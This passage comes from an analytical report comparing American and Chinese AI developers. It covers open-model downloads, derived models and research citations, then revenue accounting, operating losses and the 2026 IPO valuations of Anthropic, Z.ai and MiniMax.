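| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | 108 million | China |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 206.8 million | China |
| 7–9 billion | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 152.4 million | US |
| 10–50 billion | gpt-oss-20b | 68.3 million | US |
| 50–100 billion | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 21.6 million | US |
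| 100–250 billion | gpt-oss-120b | 37.8 million | US |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8 million | China |

American models lead in four of the seven size classes. Lifetime download totals favour older models such as Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, but gpt-oss is newer than many of the models it beats. DeepSeek's R1 has less than a quarter as many downloads as Qwen3-0.6B, a model about a thousandth of its size.

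Most of Qwen's download advantage comes from its small models. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Programmers like to use small models in automatic tests because they load quickly and cost little to run, so repeated requests inflate their counts most. People also use small models for real work, such as search and sorting documents, and the public counts don't distinguish this use from testing.

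Lambert and Brand try to correct for size and age with what they call the Relative Adoption Metric:

RAM = a model's downloads t days after release / the tenth-highest downloads at the same age in its size class.

After 30 days, Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads and the tenth-highest figure in its class was 500,000, so Qwen's RAM was 4.8. Some American and Chinese models have done very well by this measure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 20.3 after 180 days, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 11.0 after 60. Among Chinese models, GLM-5 scored 20.2 after 30 days and 7.4 after 90, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1. China's lead in total downloads therefore doesn't mean that developers prefer a Chinese model at every size.

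### Tracing a derived model to its base

Uploaders of derived models on Hugging Face can name the original model in a tag called base_model. The count of derived models therefore depends on what uploaders declare, and it leaves out models that companies adapt privately. The amount of work behind a tagged model also varies widely. The uploader may have trained it on thousands of medical records, or only compressed it to fit on a laptop.

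Lambert and Brand count a derived model only if its base is on their list and the derived model has more than five downloads. They leave out copies in the two main formats for running models on personal computers. By this count, the Chinese share of new derived models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Europe's share fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4%, as the early models of the French company Mistral became less popular.

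Qwen accounted for 69% of new derived models in February, nearly all of China's 70% share. Alibaba released the Qwen3.5 series that month, which probably raised the figure. Lambert and Brand put Qwen's usual share since May 2025 at 40% or more, so February's 70% is a poor estimate of China's normal share.

Totals vary even more with the definition. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, or more than 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. Constellation Research reported that Hugging Face's count was 151,448 in August, the same month Alibaba claimed more than 300,000. By the end of November, Hugging Face's figure had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). An analyst comparing developers has to use the same definition for all of them.

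In Hugging Face's August count, Qwen had 1.8 times as many derived models as Google, which came second with 82,506. That lead was much smaller than Qwen's lead in downloads. The third-largest source was Unsloth, an account that republishes other developers' models in compressed or easily trainable form. If someone trains Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model and names only Unsloth as the source, a simple count leaves the new model out of Alibaba's total.

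Chinese models have also become the usual base for large American releases. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* reported that most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations published from January to July 2026 were versions of Chinese ones. Many of these were conversions by the chip maker AMD, which prepares models to run well on its own hardware. The conversions show that AMD expects customers to want Chinese models, but they add no new capability.

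According to 华尔街见闻, 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads, and 1.5% of the repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. If derived models follow the same pattern, most of the 170,000 based on Qwen have hardly any users. That would weaken the fourth step in the case for open release, which depends on people using derived models in real products.

### The models scientists use

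Scientific papers are better evidence of use than downloads, because researchers normally have to say which model they worked with. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21.3 million full-text papers for the names of language models. A match does not prove that a paper used the model, because many names are ambiguous ("Gemini" may be a constellation) and authors often mention models they never used.

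Dunivin therefore trained classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to decide whether a name referred to a language model and whether the authors had used it. Another classifier removed statements about AI help with writing. For each of the first two tasks, Dunivin checked an AI model's judgements against 150 hand-labelled passages, then had the model label 1,500 more to train the classifier. The classifier for use agreed with those labels 89% of the time. The filtering left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

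The study separates papers that used one family of models from papers that used several. A researcher who compares models will include Qwen simply because it is well known. One who uses a single family has probably chosen it as a tool, which says more about preference. The figures for the first half of 2026 cover 16,125 papers with one family and 29,000 with several:

| Model family | Papers using one family | Papers using several |
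|---|---|---|
| GPT (closed) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| Gemini | 6.2% | 32.9% |
| Claude | 4.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| GPT-OSS | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Any open-weight family | 44.0% | 87.2% |

The closed GPT models' share of single-family papers has nearly halved from 80.9% in 2023. The six American families in the table still account for about 66% of those papers in 2026. Chinese open-weight models account for about 27%, or 60.5% when only open-weight models are counted, and a headline could accurately use either figure.

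GPT-OSS does much worse in papers than in downloads. Part of the reason must be that OpenAI released it in August 2025 and research takes months to write up and publish. Dunivin expects its share to rise.

Much of the growth in research use of Chinese models comes from China. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of single-family papers with a first or last author at a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026. Among papers with no visible link to China, the figure was 9.2%, up from 0.3% in 2023. Chinese models have spread abroad, but their use there is far below the worldwide average. Researchers at Chinese institutions used open-weight models from elsewhere slightly less than other researchers did. Dunivin concludes that the rise of open-weight models isn't a general turn towards open science.

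Access may explain part of the difference, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China. The data are also incomplete. Dunivin could find an author's country for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen alone, compared with 82% of papers that used a closed family over the whole period. If the Qwen papers with no identified country come mostly from one group, the true difference could be larger or smaller. The study classifies whole model families as open or closed, so it would count a paper that used Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max as open-weight research.

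### Why developers choose a model

Download counts don't record why people choose a model. Munga (2026) examines African developers' reasons in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy think tank. Many of these developers have turned to Chinese open-weight models, but Munga argues that they do so for the models' price and usefulness rather than to side with China.

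The main example is Sunflower, a language model for Uganda. Its developer built it on Qwen 3 but used Google's Gemma for newer work because Gemma's smaller models cost about as much to train, need less computing power to run, and can fit on a phone. They can also learn to handle speech, which matters where fewer people can read. The developer's reasons concern what it could do with the weights, not frontier performance.

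One project can't show how common such changes are, but cumulative counts still include Sunflower as a model derived from Qwen after its developer has moved on, along with Qwen's old downloads. The share of new derived models responds much faster. Meta's share of these fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11% eighteen months later, although Llama was still second to Qwen in total downloads.

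### Use that leaves no download

Cloud companies often keep their own copy of a model and serve thousands of customers from it, so a very popular model can have few downloads. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January the company had 27.2% of the open-model tokens in OpenRouter's data. Lambert and Brand found no matching rise in downloads. Llama had the opposite pattern, with 476 million downloads by March 2026, although Meta's models had dropped out of the ten most-used open models on OpenRouter by August 2025.

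Lambert and Brand consider downloads a fair guide to overall trends because other data on use show similar trends. Chinese models do lead among open models both in downloads and on OpenRouter, but the two measures match less well for individual labs. Qwen leads in downloads, while DeepSeek and Xiaomi had more of the OpenRouter tokens in January.

Consumer apps are a larger omission. Someone who chats with ChatGPT, Gemini or Doubao downloads no weights, publishes no derived model and usually writes no paper. To compare countries' use of these apps, analysts need surveys or web-traffic records, which count people or visits instead of files. Such counts could easily favour the American labs, as Ramp's figures on business spending did in July. Hugging Face also finds that people tend to use models most in the region that produced them, so a worldwide total can hide large differences between countries.

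### Influence, income and capability

Derived models and papers together are good evidence that Alibaba's Qwen has become the most common starting point for people who build on open weights. This gives Alibaba fairly direct influence, because the builders' tools and experiments depend on choices it made. The evidence is much weaker for Chinese AI as a whole, since Moonshot and MiniMax, whose large models drew much attention in 2026, have only a small share of the downloads.

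Readers can infer almost nothing about income from the counts. Alibaba, for example, earns nothing directly when someone downloads a free Qwen model, though it may earn money later if that person rents its cloud computers.

Downloads do not measure capability either. The most downloaded model on Lambert and Brand's list has 2 billion parameters and is not the best model. Lambert and Brand do find that the best Chinese open models overtook the best American ones on two general leaderboards in late 2024, before China took the lead in downloads. They argue that a small advantage in quality can produce a large one in adoption, because people who want an open model tend to pick the best available. But a developer who needs a model that fits on a phone cannot choose a frontier model.

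## Comparing revenue

Unlike download counts, revenue shows how much customers are willing to pay for a model. But companies use "revenue" for several kinds of figures. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about $81 billion a year by one method and about $35 billion by another, and both figures were correct.

### Run-rate, recognised and contracted revenue

Recognised revenue is what accounting rules allow a company to record for services it has delivered. Run-rate revenue is sales from a short recent period, scaled up to a full year. Contracted revenue is money customers have committed to pay for services not yet delivered.

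Anthropic's figures come from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, and from later amendments. To calculate its run-rate, Anthropic multiplies the past 28 days of usage fees by 13, which covers 364 days, and adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12 (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, 2026).

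The recognised figures look very different:

| Quarter | Anthropic's recognised revenue |
|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | $2.0 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion |
| Twelve months in total | $35.3 billion |

The first row is $4.585 billion for all of 2025 minus $2.545 billion for its first nine months, both from the research firm Sacra. Ehsan calculates that the run-rate on 30 September was about $71 billion, twice the revenue of the previous twelve months. The run-rate was higher because the first two quarters of that period supplied less than a fifth of its revenue. By 31 October the run-rate had reached $81 billion.

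A run-rate predicts the next year's revenue only if sales stay the same. A single good month can also inflate it. If customers spent an extra $500 million in a one-off burst of usage, Anthropic's formula would add $6.5 billion to the run-rate. Anthropic warns in the filing that nobody has independently verified the figure and that its growth will slow, possibly sharply. The figure can also include fees from customers whom the company later finds to have broken its rules.

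Contracted revenue should be steadier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) describes Anthropic's contracted revenue as payments received in advance plus amounts due under agreements that customers can't cancel. If a bank signs a binding two-year contract for $12 million and pays $3 million at the start, the whole $12 million is contracted, and Anthropic recognises it as the bank uses the service.

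For a company that charges mostly by usage, however, contracts cover only part of future sales. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its own commitments are fixed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts those commitments at about $895.4 billion, mostly for computing power and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of sales.

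### The latest figures

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so its figures come from people who have seen its accounts. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that put OpenAI's revenue run-rate at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped.

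Z.ai and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong and publish accounts. Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) covers Z.ai's results for the first half of 2026. Moonshot is private, and its revenue estimate comes from Bloomberg.

| Company | Revenue | Type of figure | Date or period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $81 billion | Run-rate | 31 October 2026 | Amended prospectus, reported by Ehsan |
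| Anthropic | $35.3 billion | Recognised, twelve months | To 30 September 2026 | Calculated from prospectus figures in Sacra |
| OpenAI | About $50 billion | Run-rate | End of November 2026 | Unnamed sources, relayed by Landymore |
| Z.ai | $1.6 billion | Run-rate, model platform only | August 2026 | Management, reported by Caixin |
| Z.ai | 954 million yuan (about $140 million) | Recognised, six months | To 30 June 2026 | Half-year report, covered by Caixin |
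| Moonshot | About $300 million | Annual rate | June 2026 | Bloomberg |
| MiniMax | $79 million | Recognised, twelve months | 2025 | Annual results |

The MiniMax figure is much older than the others and excludes any revenue the company gained from the 2026 surge in use of Chinese models, so it can't be ranked against Moonshot's.

Z.ai's two figures are even further apart than Anthropic's. Z.ai calculates its run-rate by multiplying August's revenue by 12. Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) uses the run-rate to calculate August's revenue at about $130 million, or roughly 900 million yuan, nearly as much as the company's revenue for the whole first half. Doubling the half-year figure gives $280 million a year, less than a fifth of the run-rate. Z.ai's business had clearly grown rapidly over the summer, but one month's revenue is weak evidence of what it will earn in a year.

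### Sales through cloud partners

Many companies buy Claude or GPT through a cloud provider they already use, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic records these sales gross, so if a customer pays $100, it counts the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records some of its cloud sales net, counting only the part it keeps.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* describes how large the effect can be. When Microsoft sells an OpenAI model on its Azure cloud for $100, OpenAI counts $20. When OpenAI sells directly for $100, it counts all $100 but passes $20 on to Microsoft, so even its "net" figure includes money it doesn't keep.

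Accounting rules allow both methods. The choice depends on which company controls the sale and is responsible for delivering the service, the accounting professor Francine McKenna says in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). The difference has caused some ill feeling, and OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, accused Anthropic in an internal memo of overstating its revenue, according to Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*.

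A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net accounting would lower the company's revenue by about 6% to 10%. Axios concluded that accounting couldn't explain the whole gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, but its calculation converts only Anthropic's figure. Converting OpenAI's figure to gross changes the comparison much more, because Microsoft keeps most of each Azure sale. Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, reports that OpenAI's run-rate was approaching $50 billion net, while a widely reported figure of $68 billion included its partners' gross sales.

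This is how the comparison changes for the end of September:

| Method | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As each company reports it | $71 billion | $50 billion | 42% |
| Both net | $64–67 billion | $50 billion | 28–33% |
| Both gross | $71 billion | $68 billion | 4% |

The last row is the least certain because Wheatley dates the first reports of the $68 billion figure to August. OpenAI's gross sales may have been higher by late September, perhaps higher than Anthropic's. Since then, Anthropic has added $10 billion in a month and OpenAI has added nothing. Anthropic is therefore well ahead in recorded revenue after partners' cuts, but the published figures are too loosely dated to show whose models customers spend more on.

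### Money that goes round

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic, supply its computing power and resell its models. Some of the money they invest comes back to them as cloud spending. If Amazon invested $10 billion and Anthropic spent $8 billion of it on Amazon's servers, Amazon would report $8 billion in sales that its own cash had paid for.

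This example inflates Amazon's revenue and leaves Anthropic's unchanged. Anthropic would inflate its own revenue if it financed customers who then spent the money on Claude. It has promised money to some companies it has invested in, but according to EconoTimes, the filing describes the value of those investments as not material.

Anthropic also can't have passed much of its investors' cash back to them so far as payment for computing power. By 30 June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so on balance it had used less than $10 billion. It spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 alone, so customers must have paid for much of its computing power. The concern is more serious for the future, because Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing power.

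Adding companies' revenues together can also count the same money more than once. In the second quarter, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were 48% of its revenue. If a customer paid Anthropic $100 and Anthropic spent $48 of that at a cloud company, the two firms would together report $148 in sales. The cloud company might then spend some of that money on Nvidia chips, and Nvidia would report it as revenue too. A total for "American AI revenue" that includes labs, clouds and chip makers can therefore be far larger than what users spend on AI.

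A revenue comparison should also leave out investment gains, because they don't come from customers. Amazon's second-quarter profit included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly from the increased value of its stake in Anthropic.

### Losses behind the sales

Anthropic reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter, which was larger than its revenue. But $21.9 billion of the loss was an accounting charge, mostly on notes that investors can exchange for shares. When the company becomes more valuable, so do the notes, and Anthropic must record the increase as a loss. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes the same point about the $80 billion net loss for the first half, and calls the business profitable because it brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it used over those six months.

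Operating profit or loss is a better guide, because it leaves out such changes. It compares sales with the cost of running the business, including research:

| Company | Period | Operating loss | Loss per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026 | $567 million | $3 |
| OpenAI | Third quarter of 2026 | $13.5 billion | At least $108 |
| Z.ai | First half of 2026 | 2.15 billion yuan | $225 |

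OpenAI's ratio is an estimate. Its annual revenue run-rate reached about $50 billion only at the end of the quarter, so its revenue for the quarter can hardly have exceeded a fourth of that, $12.5 billion. Anthropic's loss followed an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Anthropic blamed the loss on expensive computing power bought at short notice. Its costs also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations.

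High revenue from closed models doesn't necessarily cover a company's costs. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep their best models closed, but one spends more than twice what it earns, while the other roughly breaks even.

Whether a company's losses are growing or shrinking can depend on how loss is defined. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* and Huxiu's article, which reports a wider loss, cover the same accounts. Z.ai's net loss fell from 2.36 billion to 2.07 billion yuan, but its adjusted loss, which excludes share-based pay and changes in the value of financial instruments, rose from 1.75 billion to 1.96 billion. The adjusted loss is more relevant to whether the business is becoming sustainable, though it fell from 9.2 yuan to 2.1 for each yuan of revenue because revenue grew much faster.

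Losses like these may mean that investors are subsidising customers. If a lab sells $100 worth of tokens for $50, its sales only show what people will buy at half price. At Z.ai, investors are now mainly paying for future models rather than for today's tokens. In the first half of 2025, the company spent 100.4 yuan providing API services for every 100 yuan they brought in. A year later it spent 75.4 yuan, so customers now cover the cost of serving them and contribute something towards research. But Z.ai spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development, more than twice its total revenue.

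Anthropic's prices are also under pressure. Between the second and third quarters, price reductions on new models and contractual discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million. Usage grew enough that revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, compared with a rise of $6.8 billion in the second quarter. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that this was the first quarter in the filing in which revenue grew by fewer dollars than in the previous quarter.

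### AI income inside larger companies

The companies in the table depend on selling models because they have few other products. Google can earn money from Gemini through cloud contracts and subscriptions, or by using it to keep people on a search page that carries advertisements, but it doesn't report the total. Google Cloud's revenue grew 103% in the third quarter, but that revenue also comes from storage, ordinary computing and the servers it rents to Anthropic. Amazon's cloud business took in $45.98 billion, and Amazon doesn't disclose how much came from Anthropic.

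Revenue from AI models is also hard to isolate at several of the largest Chinese developers. The success of a free Qwen model may show up in Alibaba's accounts as cloud revenue. Tencent can use its models to improve its games, advertising and messaging. ByteDance uses its models to improve its video apps and, as a private company, doesn't have to publish accounts.

These gaps make it impossible to calculate either country's total income from AI models, and risky to treat the independent labs as representative of their countries. Google also runs its models in features for which users pay nothing extra. A table of model sales would show no income from those features, even if they protected billions of dollars in advertising revenue.

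### Why revenue understates open models

A closed lab collects something from nearly every use of its models, while an open-weight developer usually earns nothing from copies that others run.

Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on a closed model, then switches to an open one, rented from an independent host, that costs 90% less. That discount is the top of the range that OpenRouter's analyst gave for Chinese models. The closed lab loses $1 million, the host gains $100,000 and the open model's developer gets nothing. Total AI revenue falls by $900,000, and the customer is better off by the same amount if the new model does the job equally well. The saving is smaller if employees have to spend time correcting its mistakes.

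Customers who never switch can benefit as well. Nolan suggests that rivals' price cuts may have contributed to the pressure behind Anthropic's $600 million reduction. Anthropic's customers kept all of that money. Open models don't explain the whole reduction, since OpenAI also cut prices sharply in the summer and models become cheaper to run as engineers improve them. The figure also leaves out any price rises that Anthropic might have made with less competition.

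Hosts' income is easier to estimate, at least on OpenRouter. At late November's volume of 250 trillion tokens a week and average price of $0.14 per million, customers would have spent $35 million a week, or $1.8 billion a year, even if none of the tokens had been free. Open-weight models received a little over a quarter of the spending, so their developers and hosts together earned less than $500 million a year there, or about 0.6% of Anthropic's run-rate.

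Many companies rent open models elsewhere, but hosts would have to earn more than 160 times as much there to match Anthropic, so uncounted hosting income can't plausibly close the revenue gap. If open models have created as much value as closed ones, most of it must be in customers' savings and in products built on the models, and nobody has measured either.

### What paying customers show

People who use a model for free lose little if it disappoints them. A company that pays $100,000 a year has usually compared the alternatives, and someone there has to justify the expense. The number of Anthropic customers paying at least that much rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in a year. This is strong evidence that Claude is worth its price to many businesses, especially since they could have downloaded a capable open model for free.

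Revenue also reflects customers' disappointment with a model. Landymore attributes OpenAI's flat revenue largely to the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2, after which customers didn't increase their spending. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports the same slowdown.

Revenue can also pay for the next model. In the third quarter, Anthropic's $17.0 billion in sales nearly covered its $17.5 billion in operating expenses, including research. This supports the claim, part of the case for closed release, that sales fund more computing power. OpenAI is a much weaker example because it still needs large amounts of investors' money. Landymore cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target.

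Z.ai shows that an open-weight developer can also build a substantial business from its own service. Its half-year platform and API revenue grew about 28-fold from a year earlier to 825 million yuan, or 86.5% of its total, although anyone could download its main models. Over the same period, its older business of installing models on customers' own systems shrank by a fifth. Its total sales for the half-year were still too small to pay for its research.

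### How far the comparison goes

Among the independent labs, the American revenue lead is too large for any accounting choice to reverse. Anthropic and OpenAI have a combined run-rate of about $131 billion. The figures for Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax add up to about $2 billion, though MiniMax's is nearly a year old. Even if Moonshot and MiniMax had both grown tenfold since the dates in the table, Anthropic and OpenAI would still have about 24 times as much revenue.

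The exact ratio is much less reliable because it depends on the period. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's recognised revenue was about 115 times Z.ai's. By August, its run-rate was closer to 40 times Z.ai's, using Anthropic's July figure of $65 billion. Both comparisons are like with like, and the difference reflects Z.ai's rapid growth over the summer. Growth rates depend just as much on the period. In the year to the first half of 2026, Z.ai's revenue grew fivefold while Anthropic's grew 14-fold. But Z.ai's run-rate then rose by 60% between early July and the end of August, much faster than Anthropic's.

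These ratios also differ greatly from the one on OpenRouter, where customers spent just under three dollars on closed models for every dollar on open ones. OpenRouter's records include payments to independent hosts, while the labs' accounts include subscriptions and large direct contracts, where OpenAI and Anthropic are strongest. OpenRouter's ratio is the better measure of how developers divide their money when switching is easy, but an investor asking which independent labs can finance their own research would learn more from the labs' accounts.

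## Reading stock-market listings and valuations

A private lab can choose which of its accounts to publish, but it loses most of that choice in an initial public offering (IPO), when it first sells shares to the public. The company has to publish a prospectus with audited accounts and the main risks to its business, and investors can sue if it misleads them. The sale also produces a share price, and the company's market value is that price multiplied by the number of shares.

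A company's market value doesn't show how good its AI models are. When Anthropic listed, Apple was worth $5.1 trillion, Microsoft $3.8 trillion and Nvidia $3.6 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), an Associated Press report. SpaceX, which builds rockets as well as AI, was also worth more than Anthropic, at about $1.95 trillion. By Gul's count, none of the four competes at the frontier. OpenAI, which does, has no public share price.

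### Anthropic's first two weeks

Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share on 18 November 2026, above the $70 to $78 range it had first proposed (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The base offering was 980 million shares, and the banks running the sale then used an option to buy another 147 million. The offering raised $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders the rest (Anthropic, 2026).

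Trading began on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. The price rose 17% on the first day, fell below $83 within a week and then reached a new high:

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value, existing shares | Value, fully diluted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | $1.11 trillion | $1.50 trillion |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $1.49 trillion | $2.01 trillion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.30 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
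| 24 November, close | $81.91 | $1.10 trillion | $1.48 trillion |
| 25 November, low | $73.85 | $0.99 trillion | $1.33 trillion |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | $1.62 trillion | $2.18 trillion |

The two values differ because they are based on different share counts. The lower value uses the roughly 13.4 billion shares Anthropic had after the sale. The higher one uses the fully diluted count of about 18 billion, which adds shares that employees and others could receive later, for example through stock options. Singh, in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, explains the same split in the prospectus. The different counts also explain why press reports conflicted. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, reported $1.3 trillion and the Associated Press reported $1.75 trillion, both based on the same closing price.

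The base offering was about 5% of the company on the larger share count and 7% on the smaller. Including the banks' extra shares, Anthropic and the selling shareholders sold 8.4% of the existing shares.

### How a few shares set the price of the whole

The free float is the part of a company's shares available for public trading. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares and only 80 are for sale. If enough buyers will pay $120 each for those 80, the company's market value is $120,000. Now suppose 280 shares come up for sale and the additional buyers will pay only $70 each. The price has to fall to $70 to sell them all, which reduces the market value to $70,000, although nothing about the business has changed.

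Most of Anthropic's existing shareholders have agreed to a lock-up, which stops them from selling for a set time. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), a column by the fund manager Michael Kramer, sets out the schedule in the prospectus:

| When holders may sell | Additional shares, up to | Running total | Share of existing stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold in the offering | 1,127 million | 1.13 billion | 8% |
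| First day of trading | 315 million | 1.44 billion | 11% |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million | 1.75 billion | 13% |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | 2.05 billion | 15% |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million | 2.40 billion | 18% |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million | 2.75 billion | 21% |
| After the annual results | 1.7 billion | 4.45 billion | 33% |

Kramer warned on 20 November, when the shares closed at $88.30, that this supply could push the price down. Two weeks later the price was 37% higher, but most of the locked-up shares still couldn't be sold, so the rise doesn't refute the warning. The price still may not fall, since holders may keep their shares.

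MSCI was due to add Anthropic to its share indexes at the close of trading on 30 November, and the many funds that copy those indexes had to buy the stock whatever they thought of Claude. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) noted in advance that this forced buying would come before insiders' next chance to sell. Investors also expected Anthropic to join the Nasdaq 100, another widely copied index.

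Between the close on 24 November and the close on 3 December, the share price rose 48%, adding more than $500 billion to the value of the existing shares. 快科技's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026) attributes the swings partly to the small float. It also mentions news that Anthropic and other technology companies had backed a new American encryption standard, but that news could hardly account for a gain of this size at one of those companies. Anthropic wasn't due to publish its next accounts until the new year. *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026) calls two such weeks the wrong way to judge the listing.

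The $83 offer price is also an odd measure of investor opinion, because investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available and most of them couldn't buy at that price. People who bought the first publicly traded shares at $111.50 had lost 27% by 24 November but were up 9% by 3 December.

Some of the large buyers also had business interests that could bias their judgment of Anthropic's value. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a subsidiary of the chip manufacturer TSMC bought another $26 billion of stock privately at the offer price. All seven make chips or rent out computing power, so they can gain from Anthropic's spending even if its shares do badly.

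### The Hong Kong listings

*Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Anthropic's listing as the first by an exclusively AI company, but Z.ai and MiniMax had listed in Hong Kong ten months earlier. Oreskovic more carefully calls Anthropic the first company to list whose only business is making frontier models, which is true if the two Chinese labs were behind the frontier.

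| Company | First day of trading | Offer price | Raised | Part of company sold | First-day change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 8 January 2026 | HK$116.20 | $558 million | About 8.5% | +13% |
| MiniMax | 9 January 2026 | HK$165 | $619 million | About 9% | +109% |
| Anthropic | 19 November 2026 | $83 | $93.5 billion | 8.4% | +17% |

The three companies sold similar-sized stakes, but Anthropic's offering raised about 80 times as much as the other two combined. For a lab that needs computing power, the amount raised matters more than the first-day change in share price. MiniMax's price rose more than six times as much as Anthropic's on the first day, which mainly shows that MiniMax and its banks could have charged more for the shares.

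The Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax each sold far more shares than the public could trade at first. Cornerstone investors, who commit to buying before a Hong Kong offering opens and normally have to hold their shares for six months, bought about two-thirds of the shares Z.ai sold and more than half of those MiniMax sold. That left less than 3% of Z.ai and about 4% of MiniMax for everyone else. By 20 February, both share prices had risen to about six times the offer price.

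Moonshot is still private, so its valuation changes only when it raises money or investors trade its shares. A funding round at the end of 2025 valued it at about $4.3 billion. That was more than six months before Kimi K3, so it is a poor guide to what the company was worth afterwards.

### Why the multiples don't match

Investors often divide a company's value by its annual revenue. A company worth $10 billion with $1 billion in revenue has a multiple of 10. The calculation looks simple, but on 3 December Anthropic had at least four multiples:

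| | Revenue over twelve months ($35.3 billion) | October run-rate ($81 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing shares | 46 | 20 |
| Fully diluted | 62 | 27 |

Both 20 and 62 can come from correct calculations. For someone who plans to hold the shares for years, the fully diluted count is probably fairer, since many of the extra shares will eventually exist. It somewhat overstates the value, because employees have to pay to use their options and some will leave before they can. Hong Kong market values usually count only existing shares, so a comparison with the Chinese labs should count only Anthropic's existing shares too.

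At its first-day close, MiniMax was worth about $13.5 billion, or 170 times its 2025 revenue of $79 million. Anthropic was worth 37 times its previous twelve months' revenue at its own first-day close, based on existing shares. Investors therefore paid more than four times as much for each dollar of MiniMax's revenue as for each dollar of Anthropic's.

Expected growth explains part of that, because a small company can grow much faster than a large one if it survives. To increase its revenue tenfold, MiniMax would have needed another $711 million a year. Anthropic would need another $318 billion, far more than Nvidia earned in its 2026 financial year.

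Fast growth can quickly change a company's valuation multiple, as it did for Z.ai. At the offer price, Z.ai was worth about $6.6 billion, which was nearly 150 times its 2024 revenue of 312 million yuan but only about four times the $1.6 billion run-rate it reported for August 2026. February's much higher valuation, about $41 billion, is 26 times the August run-rate. Investors in January couldn't have known that sales would grow so fast, and one month's sales could still be a poor guide to the year.

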